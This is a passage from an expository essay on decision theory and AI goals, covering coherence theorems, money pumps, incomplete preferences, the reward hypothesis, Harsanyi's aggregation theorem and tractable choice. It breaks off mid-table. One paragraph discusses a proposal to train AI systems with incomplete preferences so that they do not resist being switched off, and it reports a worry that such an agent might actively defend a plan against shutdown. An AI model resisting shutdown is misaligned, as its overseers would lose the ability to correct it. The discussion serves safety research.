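The academic could still object that "A after paying for nothing" is a different outcome from "A with $20 less", and a worse one to them. But redescribing outcomes this freely could excuse any series of choices, just as it excused the usual choices in Allais's problem. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference, and argues that the missed chance of a free contract is a sunk cost.

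So an agent with circular preferences does risk a loss, at least if it might meet someone like the dean. But the first premise covers every departure from expected utility theory, and circular preferences are only one of them.

### What the theorems prove

Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems" to support the first premise. In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley checked these theorems and argued that none of them proves the premise.

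| Result | What it proves | Why it falls short of the premise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | An agent whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if it maximises expected utility | They do not mention losses |
| Dutch book theorems | If someone's degrees of belief break the laws of probability, a bookmaker can sell them bets that lose money for certain | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
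| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions work like probabilities | It does not mention losses or preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy escapes domination only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

(One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in all circumstances and better in some.)

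Omohundro claimed to derive expected utility theory from the absence of vulnerabilities alone. Thornley objects that the derivation overlooks the completeness axiom. An agent can have no cycles in its preferences and still, for many pairs of options, neither prefer one nor be indifferent between them.

Rohin Shah disagreed with Thornley about how serious the error was. Shah gave a short proof that if an agent puts a price on every switch from one possible world to another, and nobody can pump money out of it, then its preferences are not circular. That looks like a coherence theorem. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that avoiding circular preferences falls far short of maximising expected utility. Shah also pointed out that any summary of a theorem in English leaves out some of its assumptions. In this proof, for example, completeness is implicit in the assumption that the agent has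 a price for every switch.

They agreed on the mathematics. The complete class theorem supports something close to the first premise for an agent with complete and transitive preferences. The argument therefore depends on whether an agent can treat some options as incomparable without ending up worse off.

### Can an agent afford incomparable options?

An agent that has to choose between two options will always pick one, so a single choice doesn't show whether it finds them incomparable. Thornley's test is to improve one option slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot once it contains $11. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album probably won't come to prefer the egg when a dollar is added to it. If they don't, the two options are incomparable for them, and their preferences are incomplete.

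This insensitivity to small changes seems to make the person vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose a dealer offers to swap the person's egg for the album. The person has no preference, so they might accept. The dealer then offers to return the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar. Again the person has no preference, so they might accept, and they end up with the egg and a dollar less.

Thornley's solution is a policy of remembering the options you have turned down and never choosing one that is worse than one of them. After giving up the egg, the person won't accept the egg minus a dollar, so they keep the album. This doesn't go against their preferences, because they didn't prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album.

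The policy never forces an agent that can foresee its choices to act against its preferences. Suppose the agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The policy rules out Y because it is worse than X, but the agent likes Z even less than Y. Both options are then worse than X, so an agent that saw this choice coming would not have turned down X. The proof assumes that the agent knows which trades are coming, can reason backwards and has transitive strict preferences. If the agent doesn't know what is coming, we can blame a loss on its ignorance rather than its preferences.

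Gustafsson agrees that the dealer's scheme is poor, since the person might keep the album. *Money-Pump Arguments* therefore gives a longer scheme that seems to force a payment. The person starts with the egg and knows that the dealer will make up to four offers, stopping as soon as the person accepts one.

| Offer | Result of accepting | Possible results of declining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Egg minus $1 | Egg minus $2, or album |
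| 2 | Egg minus $2 | Album |
| 3 | Album | Egg, or album minus $1 |
| 4 | Album minus $1 | Egg |

We can work through the table from the bottom. At offer 4 the person might accept or decline. At offer 3 they should take the album, because declining could leave them with the album minus a dollar and could not lead to anything they prefer to the album. Declining offer 2 therefore leads to the album, which they can't compare with the egg minus $2, so they might accept or decline. At offer 1, declining could lead to the egg minus $2 and could not lead to anything they prefer to the egg minus $1, so they accept and pay a dollar for an egg they could have kept for free.

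Thornley's policy blocks this scheme too. A person who declined the egg minus $1 would refuse the egg minus $2, and someone who declined the album would refuse the album minus $1. Either way, the person would end up with the egg or the album and pay nothing.

Gustafsson rules out such policies by assuming that the rational choice at any point depends only on the options still available. On this view, an egg the agent has already given up is a sunk cost. In a reply to the proposal, Gustafsson says that an agent at the second choice has "no reason at that node" to refuse the egg minus a dollar, because nothing still on offer is better. In the book, Gustafsson considers several ways of sticking to a plan and finds all of them implausible as answers to money pumps. One of them, following a plan unless you prefer to abandon it, is close to Thornley's policy, and Gustafsson accepts that requiring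 it would block the argument for completeness.

This is hard to settle as a question about rationality, because at the second choice the agent has no reason to refuse the reduced egg and no reason to accept it. But Gustafsson's reply seems irrelevant to predicting how capable agents will act. An engineer can give a machine a memory and a rule for breaking ties, and the machine will then keep its dollar whether or not the rule is rationally justified. The argument for completeness also assumes that preferences are irrational if they would cause trouble in even one possible situation, however unlikely, and a designer who only wants a machine to succeed need not accept that.

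This gap also affects the other axioms, because Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity, independence and continuity all depend on completeness, though the argument against cycles of strict preference does not.

### Passing up certain gains

Avoiding losses may be too low a standard. An agent that refused every trade would never lose money, but it would miss many opportunities. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* distinguishes avoiding money pumps from taking certain gains, since an agent may do the first without doing the second.

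The dialogue concerns *Why Subagents?*, a 2019 essay in which the AI researcher John Wentworth argued that the world's financial markets don't maximise a utility function. A market of traders who each maximise utility can be impossible to exploit, yet where it ends up depends on the path it took, so no single utility function describes it. Wentworth concluded that a committee of utility maximisers, each with a veto, might be a better model of an agent than a single maximiser.

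Wentworth later withdrew this conclusion after discussions with Nate Soares, another AI researcher. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and David Lorell, 2023) explains why, using the example of a two-member committee that orders pizza. The members value the toppings as follows.

| Member | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
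| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

A two-member committee swaps its pizza for another only if both members prefer the new one. No utility function describes its choices. The committee has no preference between mushroom and anchovy, or between anchovy and pepperoni, so all three would need the same utility. But both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so pepperoni would need a higher utility than mushroom.

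Nobody can pump money out of this committee, but it misses out on gains. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so the committee can get stuck with mushroom even though two swaps would have brought it pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell suggest a contract in which each member gives up one of these vetoes.

Dropping both vetoes outright can leave one member worse off. Suppose that over many dinners the committee will have 30 chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and, on other evenings, 90 chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni. If both members drop their vetoes, David gains 60 units from the first kind of swap but loses 90 from the second. They can instead agree that John always drops his veto and David drops his with probability 1/3. On average, 30 pizzas then change from mushroom to anchovy and 30 from anchovy to pepperoni. The number of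 anchovy pizzas stays the same, 30 mushroom pizzas are in effect replaced by pepperoni, and each member expects to gain 30 units.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract of this kind is available whenever an agent prefers one state to another and can't compare a third state with either. An agent that keeps making such improvements will stop only when a utility function describes its preferences. That function ranks states but not lotteries, so the result falls short of expected utility theory. Wentworth and Lorell call their argument informal and list several gaps in it. It assumes that the members agree about which offers are likely. It also assumes that they ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract. This combination makes more sense if something outside the agent, such as a designer or a training process, sets its preferences in advance.

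In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replies that the trouble comes from the veto rule, not from incomplete preferences. An agent that can foresee the pepperoni offer will accept anchovy to get it. If it can't foresee the offer, it will never know what it missed, so the missed gain gives it no reason to change its preferences. Thornley compares this to failing to buy a lottery ticket that turns out to have won.

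Wentworth answers that real agents can plan ahead without knowing exactly which trades they will be offered, and that small decision trees hide this problem. Thornley then extends the rule to uncertain offers. If pepperoni has a 50 per cent chance of being available later, accepting anchovy is a gamble between ending up with anchovy and pepperoni. The agent may prefer this gamble to mushroom, prefer mushroom, or find the two incomparable, but neither choice gives up a certain gain.

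A designer could still do better by completing a short-sighted agent's preferences in advance, but only in some environments. Suppose the agent chooses between the egg and the album. In half of its situations, choosing the album leads to a later offer of the egg plus a dollar. In the other half, choosing the egg leads to a later offer of the album plus a dollar. If the agent chooses the egg with probability p, it misses an improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is, so a fixed preference doesn't help. If the first kind of situation instead has a probability of 0.6, always choosing the album reduces the chance of a miss to 0.4, while giving the agent foresight reduces it to zero.

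### Petersen's theorems

Petersen (2023) turns this defence into a set of theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. They describe an agent that considers the plans still open and acceptable to it, rules out any that was worse than another of these plans at an earlier point, and may follow any that remains. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a certain loss or passes up a certain gain, even when chance events affect the results.

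The theorems require the agent's preferences to be stable and to have no cycle that includes a strict preference. If the agent reconsiders its plans at every step, the result under uncertainty also requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The result doesn't need this restriction if the agent reasons backwards. The decision tree can be arbitrarily large, which answers part of Wentworth's complaint, but the agent must still know the tree and have probabilities for the offers it might meet.

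These results show that the first premise is false as a general claim about planning agents. But an agent might still fill in its preferences as it makes more choices, and end up behaving like a maximiser. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay. Petersen also proves a limit on how far agents that discover unforeseen choices along the way can fill in their preferences. If the options fall into groups that the agent can't compare with each other, there is always at least one option from each group such that the agent's choice between these options remains arbitrary. The proof doesn't cover chance events.

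Wentworth was not satisfied, because an agent that chooses a plan at the start and then follows it behaves from then on as though its preferences were complete. This matters for the proposal in Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) to train AI systems to have incomplete preferences, so that they remain useful but don't resist being switched off. Wentworth feared that an agent following Petersen's rule would pick a plan in which somebody presses the off button, or one in which nobody does, and then actively defend it. Petersen replied that Thornley's proposal adds further requirements to prevent this, but he had not yet worked out how an agent that met them all would behave.

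Thornley also concedes that an agent may have no reason to preserve its incomplete preferences. If it can't compare the egg with the album, it won't object to someone making it prefer the egg. And for every agent that follows Petersen's rule, there may be another with complete preferences that does just as well and is simpler to build. Petersen's theorems show that a capable agent can do without a utility function, but they don't show that this is likely.

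### Would capable agents avoid exploitation?

The philosopher Adam Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness does work as a guide to how advanced AI will behave, but thinks the overall argument fails for other reasons. One is that an agent can violate continuity without losing for certain. An agent that will pay a penny to avoid any risk of some terrible outcome, however small the risk, violates continuity, but each penny buys it a small reduction in risk. Gustafsson also describes the argument for continuity as only "almost" a money pump.

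Bales also doubts the second premise. Many company boards decide by majority vote, although this can produce circular preferences. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each director's preferences can be consistent, but the board as a whole prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies face strong competition, so if circular preferences were very expensive, we might expect boards to have abandoned majority voting.

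Losses to money pumps may be rare because they require someone who discovers the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and controls the goods in question. Such a person could often use fraud, threats or better information instead, which work just as well against a perfect utility maximiser.

Avoiding exploitation also has drawbacks. An agent that spends time making its preferences consistent has less time to learn about the stock market, for instance, and exact maximisation can require a lot of computation. Bales describes another drawback for a machine designing its own successor. Suppose the machine prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It could remove the circle by building a successor that prefers A to C. But that successor would pay to swap C for A, which the present machine regards as a change for the worse.

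Finally, Bales points out that the conclusion would predict nothing even if it were true, because any behaviour fits some utility function. A weaker claim still holds, that the risk of exploitation will push advanced AI towards behaving more like a maximiser, mainly in situations that it often meets and where others could take advantage of it. Useful predictions would also need evidence about the system's goals. Bales recommends using expected utility theory as one model among several.

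### Pressure towards consistency

Grace argues that this kind of pressure exists and could act in three ways. An agent may correct its own inconsistencies, its makers may correct them, or consistent agents may outcompete inconsistent ones. Grace answers the triviality objection by arguing that the pressure depends on what is going on inside the agent. The agent may have conflicting aims that give it a reason to change, even if some utility function fits its behaviour.

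For example, suppose an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for something no better than the original membership. The program may have wanted this series of purchases. But if it was trying to get a good membership and save money, and weighted these aims differently at each step, then both the program and anyone who maintains it have a reason to change how it chooses.

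Grace expects such changes to be small. An agent that sometimes trades a red ball for ten blue ones and sometimes demands fifteen will probably settle on about twelve, rather than develop a new desire for one particular sequence of trades. It will also waste less and so pursue its original aims more effectively. Grace concludes that pressure to be consistent usually also pushes an agent towards goal-directed behaviour.

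This seems right for agents whose aims conflict in the way Grace describes. The pressure looks weaker for agents that find some options incomparable, since they can use memory and foresight to avoid the losses without adding any preferences. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is, and notes that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. Some evidence even points the other way, since many animals come closer than people to satisfying the axioms. This may be because an agent with a richer picture of the world has more preferences to keep in order.

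By 2026, part of the debate had shifted from theorems to what developers can train and what customers will want. A chess engine considers only legal moves, so it never tries to win by hacking its opponent's computer, and this doesn't make it worse at chess. A company could in principle train a trading system to maximise profit, then train a second system to copy the first except where the first would break the law. That might take two training runs instead of one, and the company would need a way to recognise illegal trades during training. Legality is harder to assess than profit, which can be measured every day, because court judgments take years.

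## Can every goal be written as a score on states of the world?

Anyone building a maximiser has to write down what it should maximise. In reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error, the designer writes a reward function, and the agent learns to increase the sum of the rewards it collects. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time, a claim known as the reward hypothesis (quoted in Taha, *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*).

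The sum usually discounts later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards 2, −1, 0 and 4 add up to 2 − 0.9 + 0 + (0.729 × 4), or about 4.02. The reward function is also usually *Markov*, meaning it depends only on the agent's latest experience, such as its current state and action. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to expressions in a language. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank ways of behaving in the same order. On this view, Sutton's hypothesis is a claim about which rankings rewards can express.

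The hypothesis is trivially true if a goal means a single way of behaving, or policy, that needs no memory. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, the designer can then reward every action that matches the policy, much as Shah's function did for the twitching robot. But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, explain that training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies correctly. A courier robot rewarded only for following the ideal route might score better for one wrong turn into a canal than for a harmless detour of three streets.

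### Tasks that no reward can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) tests the hypothesis on three richer kinds of task. In the simplest, the designer divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable. In the second, the designer ranks policies, for instance as great, good and bad. In the third, the designer ranks histories of a fixed length, which allows instructions such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least reach the halfway point within twenty". The paper proves that each kind includes some tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

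"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" gives the example of a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, no matter which. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction. If the state records only the robot's position, no reward function makes these four policies better than all the others.

A smaller case shows how this can happen. Suppose a robot alternates between two rooms, whichever button it presses, and each room has a left and a right button. The designer wants it to use a different button in each room, so left–right and right–left are acceptable policies, and left–left and right–right are not. A policy's value is the total reward from its button in the first room plus the total reward from its button in the second. Each pair of policies uses each button once in each room, so the two pairs have the same total value. The acceptable policies therefore can't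 both be better than the unacceptable ones.

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function if there is one. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

1. List the "fringe" policies, which differ from an acceptable policy in exactly one action.
2. For each acceptable or fringe policy, calculate how often the agent can expect to visit each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, and these visits are the weights.
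3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value, and every fringe policy to fall short of it by at least some margin.
4. Use linear programming, a standard method for solving sets of linear constraints, to find the rewards that make this margin as large as possible.

If the largest margin is above zero, the algorithm returns the rewards. Otherwise, it reports that none exist. In the two-room case, let both acceptable policies have value v. The values of the two fringe policies, left–left and right–right, must then add up to 2v, so they can't both be below v, and the algorithm reports failure. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, provided the rewards can take any numerical value.

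In small random worlds, a set of acceptable policies often has no suitable reward function. Abel and colleagues sampled 200 random sets at a time, mostly in worlds with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had none. Fewer sets had one as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them, so a designer may need to know in advance where the agent will operate.

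### The conditions under which the hypothesis holds

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express a goal. The paper treats a goal as a preference ordering over lotteries whose outcomes are finite histories. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some time onwards, the histories it produces are at least as good. The discount factor may vary from step to step.

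If the preferences obey the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, some utility function on histories describes them. The designer can then define the reward for a step as how much it raises the utility of the history so far. This always works, but calculating the reward can require remembering the whole history. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, to get a reward that depends only on the latest step.

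In words, putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. If t is the step, A and B are the histories, and γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1, then:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

For example, if A has a utility of 10, B has a utility of 4 and γ(t) is 0.9, putting t before both shrinks the gap between them from 6 to 5.4. The axiom can also be stated without utilities, as a requirement that the agent be indifferent between two lotteries. If γ(t) is 1, the first lottery gives an equal chance of "t, then A" and of B alone, and the second gives an equal chance of "t, then B" and of A alone. Indifference here means that the agent doesn't mind which history the extra step delays. For other values of γ(t), each lottery gives the history that starts with t a probability of 1/(1 + γ(t)).

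Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences obey all five axioms if and only if they rank lotteries by expected utility and there is a Markov reward r and discount γ for which the utility u satisfies u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h) for every step t and history h. They also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

The two-room task violates the fifth axiom. Pressing right in the second room is better than pressing left if the agent pressed left in the first room, but worse if it pressed right. The axiom allows an earlier step to shrink the difference between two continuations, but not to reverse their order.

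*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes the reward hypothesis as "axiomatically settled". That seems right if it means we know which preferences a Markov reward can express, but we must still ask whether the goals we care about obey the axioms. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that our goals always do. Completeness rules out goals that involve incomparable values, such as happiness and justice, and independence rules out the usual choices in Allais's problem. They recommend that designers keep using rewards but check what they are giving up.

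Even an ordinary business rule can violate independence. Suppose a driverless taxi should earn as much as possible while keeping its average delay to at most five minutes. Plan A earns $10 with a delay of four minutes, and plan B earns $20 with a delay of eight. The company prefers A because B breaks the limit. Now suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the taxi will stay in the garage, with no earnings and no delay. Plan A then earns $5 on average with an average delay of two minutes, and plan B earns $10 with a delay of four. Both plans now meet the limit, so the company prefers B. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with constraints on averages don't always fit the axioms.

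### Several aims, caution and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate looked at three families of goals that designers often have. For each, they required the reward to reproduce the designer's whole ranking of policies.

The first family combines several rewards. A single reward can replace them only if the combined goal is equivalent to a weighted sum. A single reward therefore can't express putting safety first and using speed only to break ties, because with any finite weights a large enough gain in speed outweighs a small enough loss of safety. It also can't express maximising the lowest reward, or maximising the number of rewards that reach a threshold, except in special cases where the combination makes no real difference.

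The second family involves risk aversion. A designer might prefer a policy that reliably collects 5 units of reward to one with an equal chance of 11 or 0, although the second collects 5.5 on average. Expected utility theory can represent this preference, for instance by making utility the square root of the total reward. The safe policy then scores 2.24 and the risky one 1.66. But Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can make such a change to the total in general. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all conceivable histories in the same order, their totals can differ only in scale and zero point.

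Taking the square root of the total gives later units less value. The first unit adds 1 and the second adds only 0.41, so the reward for collecting a unit depends on how many the agent already has. This kind of caution is therefore a problem for scores on states but not for expected utility theory, whereas the caution in Allais's problem conflicts with both.

The third family, which Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, consists of goals about what the agent *could* do. For example, a robot might be told to always remain able to return to its starting point. It never has to go back, so we can't tell from its path alone whether it obeyed. In a known building, the designer could list every position from which return is impossible and penalise the robot for entering any of them. But the list would be different in another building, and Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward expresses such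 a task in every environment, unless the task doesn't actually depend on the environment.

Modal goals can make a machine safer when its training environment was inaccurate. For example, a robot that avoids every place from which an accident could quickly follow has a margin for error, unlike a robot that avoids only accidents. Researchers have built special learning algorithms for some tasks in each of the three families, so a machine may still be able to learn a goal that no Markov reward can express.

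### Aims with different time preferences

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows that two simple aims can produce a goal that no Markov reward expresses. Each day an agent either works or plays. Play earns 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds up the two discounted totals.

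| Plan | Value on the first day |
| --- | --- |
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But if the agent recalculates tomorrow, it faces the same table and plays again. It ends up always playing, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that, given some technical conditions, no Markov combination works for every set of aims with different discount factors if the combined preferences must meet three requirements. They must obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, rank two options equally whenever the options are equally good by every separate aim, and rank tomorrow's choices the same way today as they will tomorrow.

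The solution is to let the weight of each aim change over time. After one day, the agent multiplies the weight of play by 0.5 and the weight of work by 0.9. On the first day it compares 0.5 for playing with 0.3 for working, so it plays. On the second day it compares 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5) for playing with 0.27 (0.9 × 0.3) for working, so it works, and it keeps working after that.

A consistent plan of this kind follows the first day's preferences on every later day. That may suit a student with an essay to finish, but it is harder to accept when the plan extends to later generations. Pitis therefore also suggests gradually reducing the influence of past weights, which sacrifices a little consistency so that later preferences count.

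### Fairness and the coin toss

Skalse and Abate's theorem about combining rewards is closely related to a result about groups of people that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it for a fixed population and a finite set of outcomes. There is one ranking of lotteries for each person, according to how good they are for that person, and one overall ranking. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem has three conditions:

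1. Each person's ranking obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The overall ranking obeys them too.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that the overall value of a lottery is a weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities, with positive weights. By the third condition, overall value depends only on each person's expected utility. Expected utilities are averages, so mixing two lotteries in equal parts puts each person's expected utility, and the overall value, halfway between their levels in the two lotteries. The same holds for every other proportion, and only a weighted sum has this property.

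According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Harsanyi's 1955 version used a weaker third condition, which only requires overall indifference when everyone is indifferent. Pitis prefers this version because it allows a negative weight for a sociopath's wishes. The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, and can fail if they don't.

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that Harsanyi's formula gives no value to a fair lottery. Suppose Alice and Bob both want a cake that can't be cut. Each has a utility of 1 for getting it and 0 otherwise, and the formula weights their utilities by a and b.

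| Choice | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Weighted sum | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give it to Alice | 1 | 0 | a | 0 |
| Give it to Bob | 0 | 1 | b | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | (a + b)/2 | 0.25 |

The coin toss scores halfway between a and b, so it can never score higher than both outcomes. If the weights are equal, giving the cake to Alice is as good as tossing for it. Many people would disagree, because Alice and Bob have equal claims and a toss gives each a chance.

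Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of agents, accepts this judgement and rejects the independence axiom. In the simplest version of Garrabrant's alternative, a group multiplies its members' expected utilities instead of adding them. As the last column shows, the coin toss then wins. Garrabrant's own example is a married couple who would choose Boston over Atlanta but may get a job offer in California. We can add some utilities to see how it works:

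| City | Alice | Bob | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| California | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Boston beats Atlanta by a product of 4 to 3. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance of the job in California, and the couple must decide where to go if it falls through. With Atlanta as the fallback, Alice expects 1.4 and Bob 8.2, for a product of about 11.5. With Boston, Alice expects 1 and Bob 8.8, for a product of 8.8. They choose Atlanta because Bob does well in the likelier case. This reversal violates independence, since California is equally likely under both plans.

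This seems to expose the couple to a money pump, since once the job has fallen through, they might pay a penny to move to Boston instead. Garrabrant answers that they would stick to Atlanta because the plan was fair when they made it. They need to stick to their plans, because if Alice won the toss for the cake and the pair applied the product rule again, another toss would score 0.25 and letting her eat the cake would score 0, so they would keep tossing and never eat. As with Thornley's policy for incomparable options, the agent avoids these problems by remembering what it could have had.

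Defenders of independence can say that Bob should compensate Alice for moving, though Garrabrant assumes the decision is too large for any payment to make up for it. They can also reject the intuition about fairness. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* warns that adding a separate term for equality to the sum can lead to choices that everyone opposes. For example, a rule that penalises unequal results might give Alice and Bob 0.49 each for certain when a coin toss would give each an expected 0.5. This is a good objection to penalising unequal results, but it doesn't apply to the product rule, which scores the toss at 0.25 and the certain result at 0.24.

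Amartya Sen and John Weymark also objected that the von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities summed in Harsanyi's theorem may not measure well-being, in which case the theorem doesn't support utilitarianism. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise numerical scale before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to supply one.

A group may also have no overall ranking that obeys the axioms. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes this problem for reward models, which learn to score an AI system's responses from people's comparisons. Like the votes of the three company directors, pooled comparisons can favour the first response over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. Scores can't reproduce this circle, because the three differences in score, taken in that order, always add up to zero and so can't all be positive.

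Another approach is to treat fairness as part of how an agent decides. *Conceptual problems with utility functions* uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Many splits are possible, and people use ideas of fairness to settle on one. The essay concludes that human values belong partly to the decision process, not only to a function on world states. One commenter replied that we could simply include fairness in the utility function.

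In 2025, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed modelling an agent as a coalition that has a decision procedure as well as members with their own values. In the cake example, this separates what Alice and Bob want from how they settle a conflict. If they took turns instead of tossing the coin, their behaviour would change even though neither of them wanted anything different. A single utility function for the pair would have to change too, which would obscure that their individual desires had stayed the same. But anyone who can invent both the members and the procedure can fit almost any behaviour, so the model is most useful when we can identify them independently, as with a married couple or a company board.

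### Packing history into the state

A strong defence of rewards against most of these examples is that the designer left something out of the state. A Markov reward can depend on the past if the state includes the relevant facts about it.

| Goal | What to add to the state |
| --- | --- |
| Press a different button in each room | The last button pressed |
| Prefer a reliable total to a gamble | The total reward so far |
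| Play for one day, then work | The current weight of each aim |
| Settle equal claims by a coin toss | Whether there was a toss, and who won |

In the two-room task, the reward can then be 1 for pressing a different button from the last one. Without discounting, the cautious agent's reward at each step can be the increase in the square root of the running total, so that the rewards add up to the square root of the final total, as the designer wanted. If getting the cake after a fair toss has a utility of 1.1 and getting it without one has a utility of 1, the agent can prefer the coin toss to both alternatives without violating independence.

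The additions in the table are small because someone had already worked out which facts mattered. A designer who doesn't know which facts matter may have to include the whole history in the state. There are so many possible histories that a learning agent would almost never meet the same state twice, so it would have little experience of any one state to learn from. Abel and colleagues gave this as one reason for studying Markov rewards. Pitis's method avoids the problem by storing one extra number for each aim.

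Adding detail to the states also weakens the model's claims, as redescribing the outcomes did in Allais's problem. The extra 0.1 for a fair toss is informative only if it also predicts when the pair will toss for other things.

For some goals, adding a record of the past to the state is not enough. A robot needs to know what its environment allows to tell whether it can still return to its starting point, and a complete record of where it has been may not contain that information. A longer history also doesn't help a designer who finds happiness and justice incomparable, because any reward function will still rank every pair of histories or treat them as exactly equal.

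## When can the best action be computed?

An agent with the right utility function still has to find the action that scores highest. This is easy when there are few options, but a decision often consists of many smaller choices, and each extra yes-or-no choice doubles the number of combinations. Fifty such choices give about 10¹⁵ combinations. A computer that checked a billion combinations a second would need 13 days to go through them. With 60 choices it would need 36 years, and with 100, about 40 trillion years.

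If an agent's choices don't interact, it can make each one separately, so fifty choices between two options take only 100 evaluations. The difficulty of finding the best action therefore depends on how the utility function combines the choices.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in time that grows at most as a polynomial in the length of its description. The class P contains the tractable yes-or-no problems. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

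### When every choice interacts

In *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2021), the economist Modibo Camara worked out what this belief implies for expected utility theory. The agent in the paper makes n choices, each from its own list of lotteries, and can combine them in any way. An outcome is a list of n numbers, such as the income from each of n assets. The agent counts as rational if its choices always maximise the expected value of a single continuous utility function.

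Camara's Theorem 1 concerns symmetric utility functions, whose value stays the same when two numbers in the list are swapped. If P differs from NP, an agent can tractably maximise such a function only if the function is a sum of separate parts, one for each choice.

An investor cares only about total income, and their utility is its square root. They hold two assets and can choose whether each pays £100 on heads or £100 on tails of the same fair coin toss. If both pay on heads, the investor gets £200 or nothing, for an expected utility of about 7.1. If one pays on heads and the other on tails, the investor gets £100 for certain, for a utility of 10. Neither version of an asset is better by itself, so the investor has to consider the two assets together. An investor whose utility is simply the total doesn't need to, because every combination pays £100 on average.

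A function of total income splits into separate parts only if its graph is a straight line. Theorem 1 therefore implies that an investor who cares about total income and tractably maximises expected utility must be indifferent to risk.

The proof shows that a fast maximiser could solve MAX 2-SAT, a problem that computer scientists believe to be intractable. The problem starts with a row of switches and a list of conditions such as "switch 1 is on or switch 2 is off", and the task is to find the setting that meets as many conditions as possible. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would prove that P equals NP. To turn this into a problem for our investor, we replace each switch with an asset that has an "on" version and an "off" version, and each condition with two equally likely scenarios. In scenario 1, each of the two assets named in the condition pays £100 if its setting meets the condition.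 In scenario 2, each pays £17.16 if its setting does not. All other assets pay nothing.

| Settings that meet the condition | Income in scenario 1 | Income in scenario 2 | Average utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
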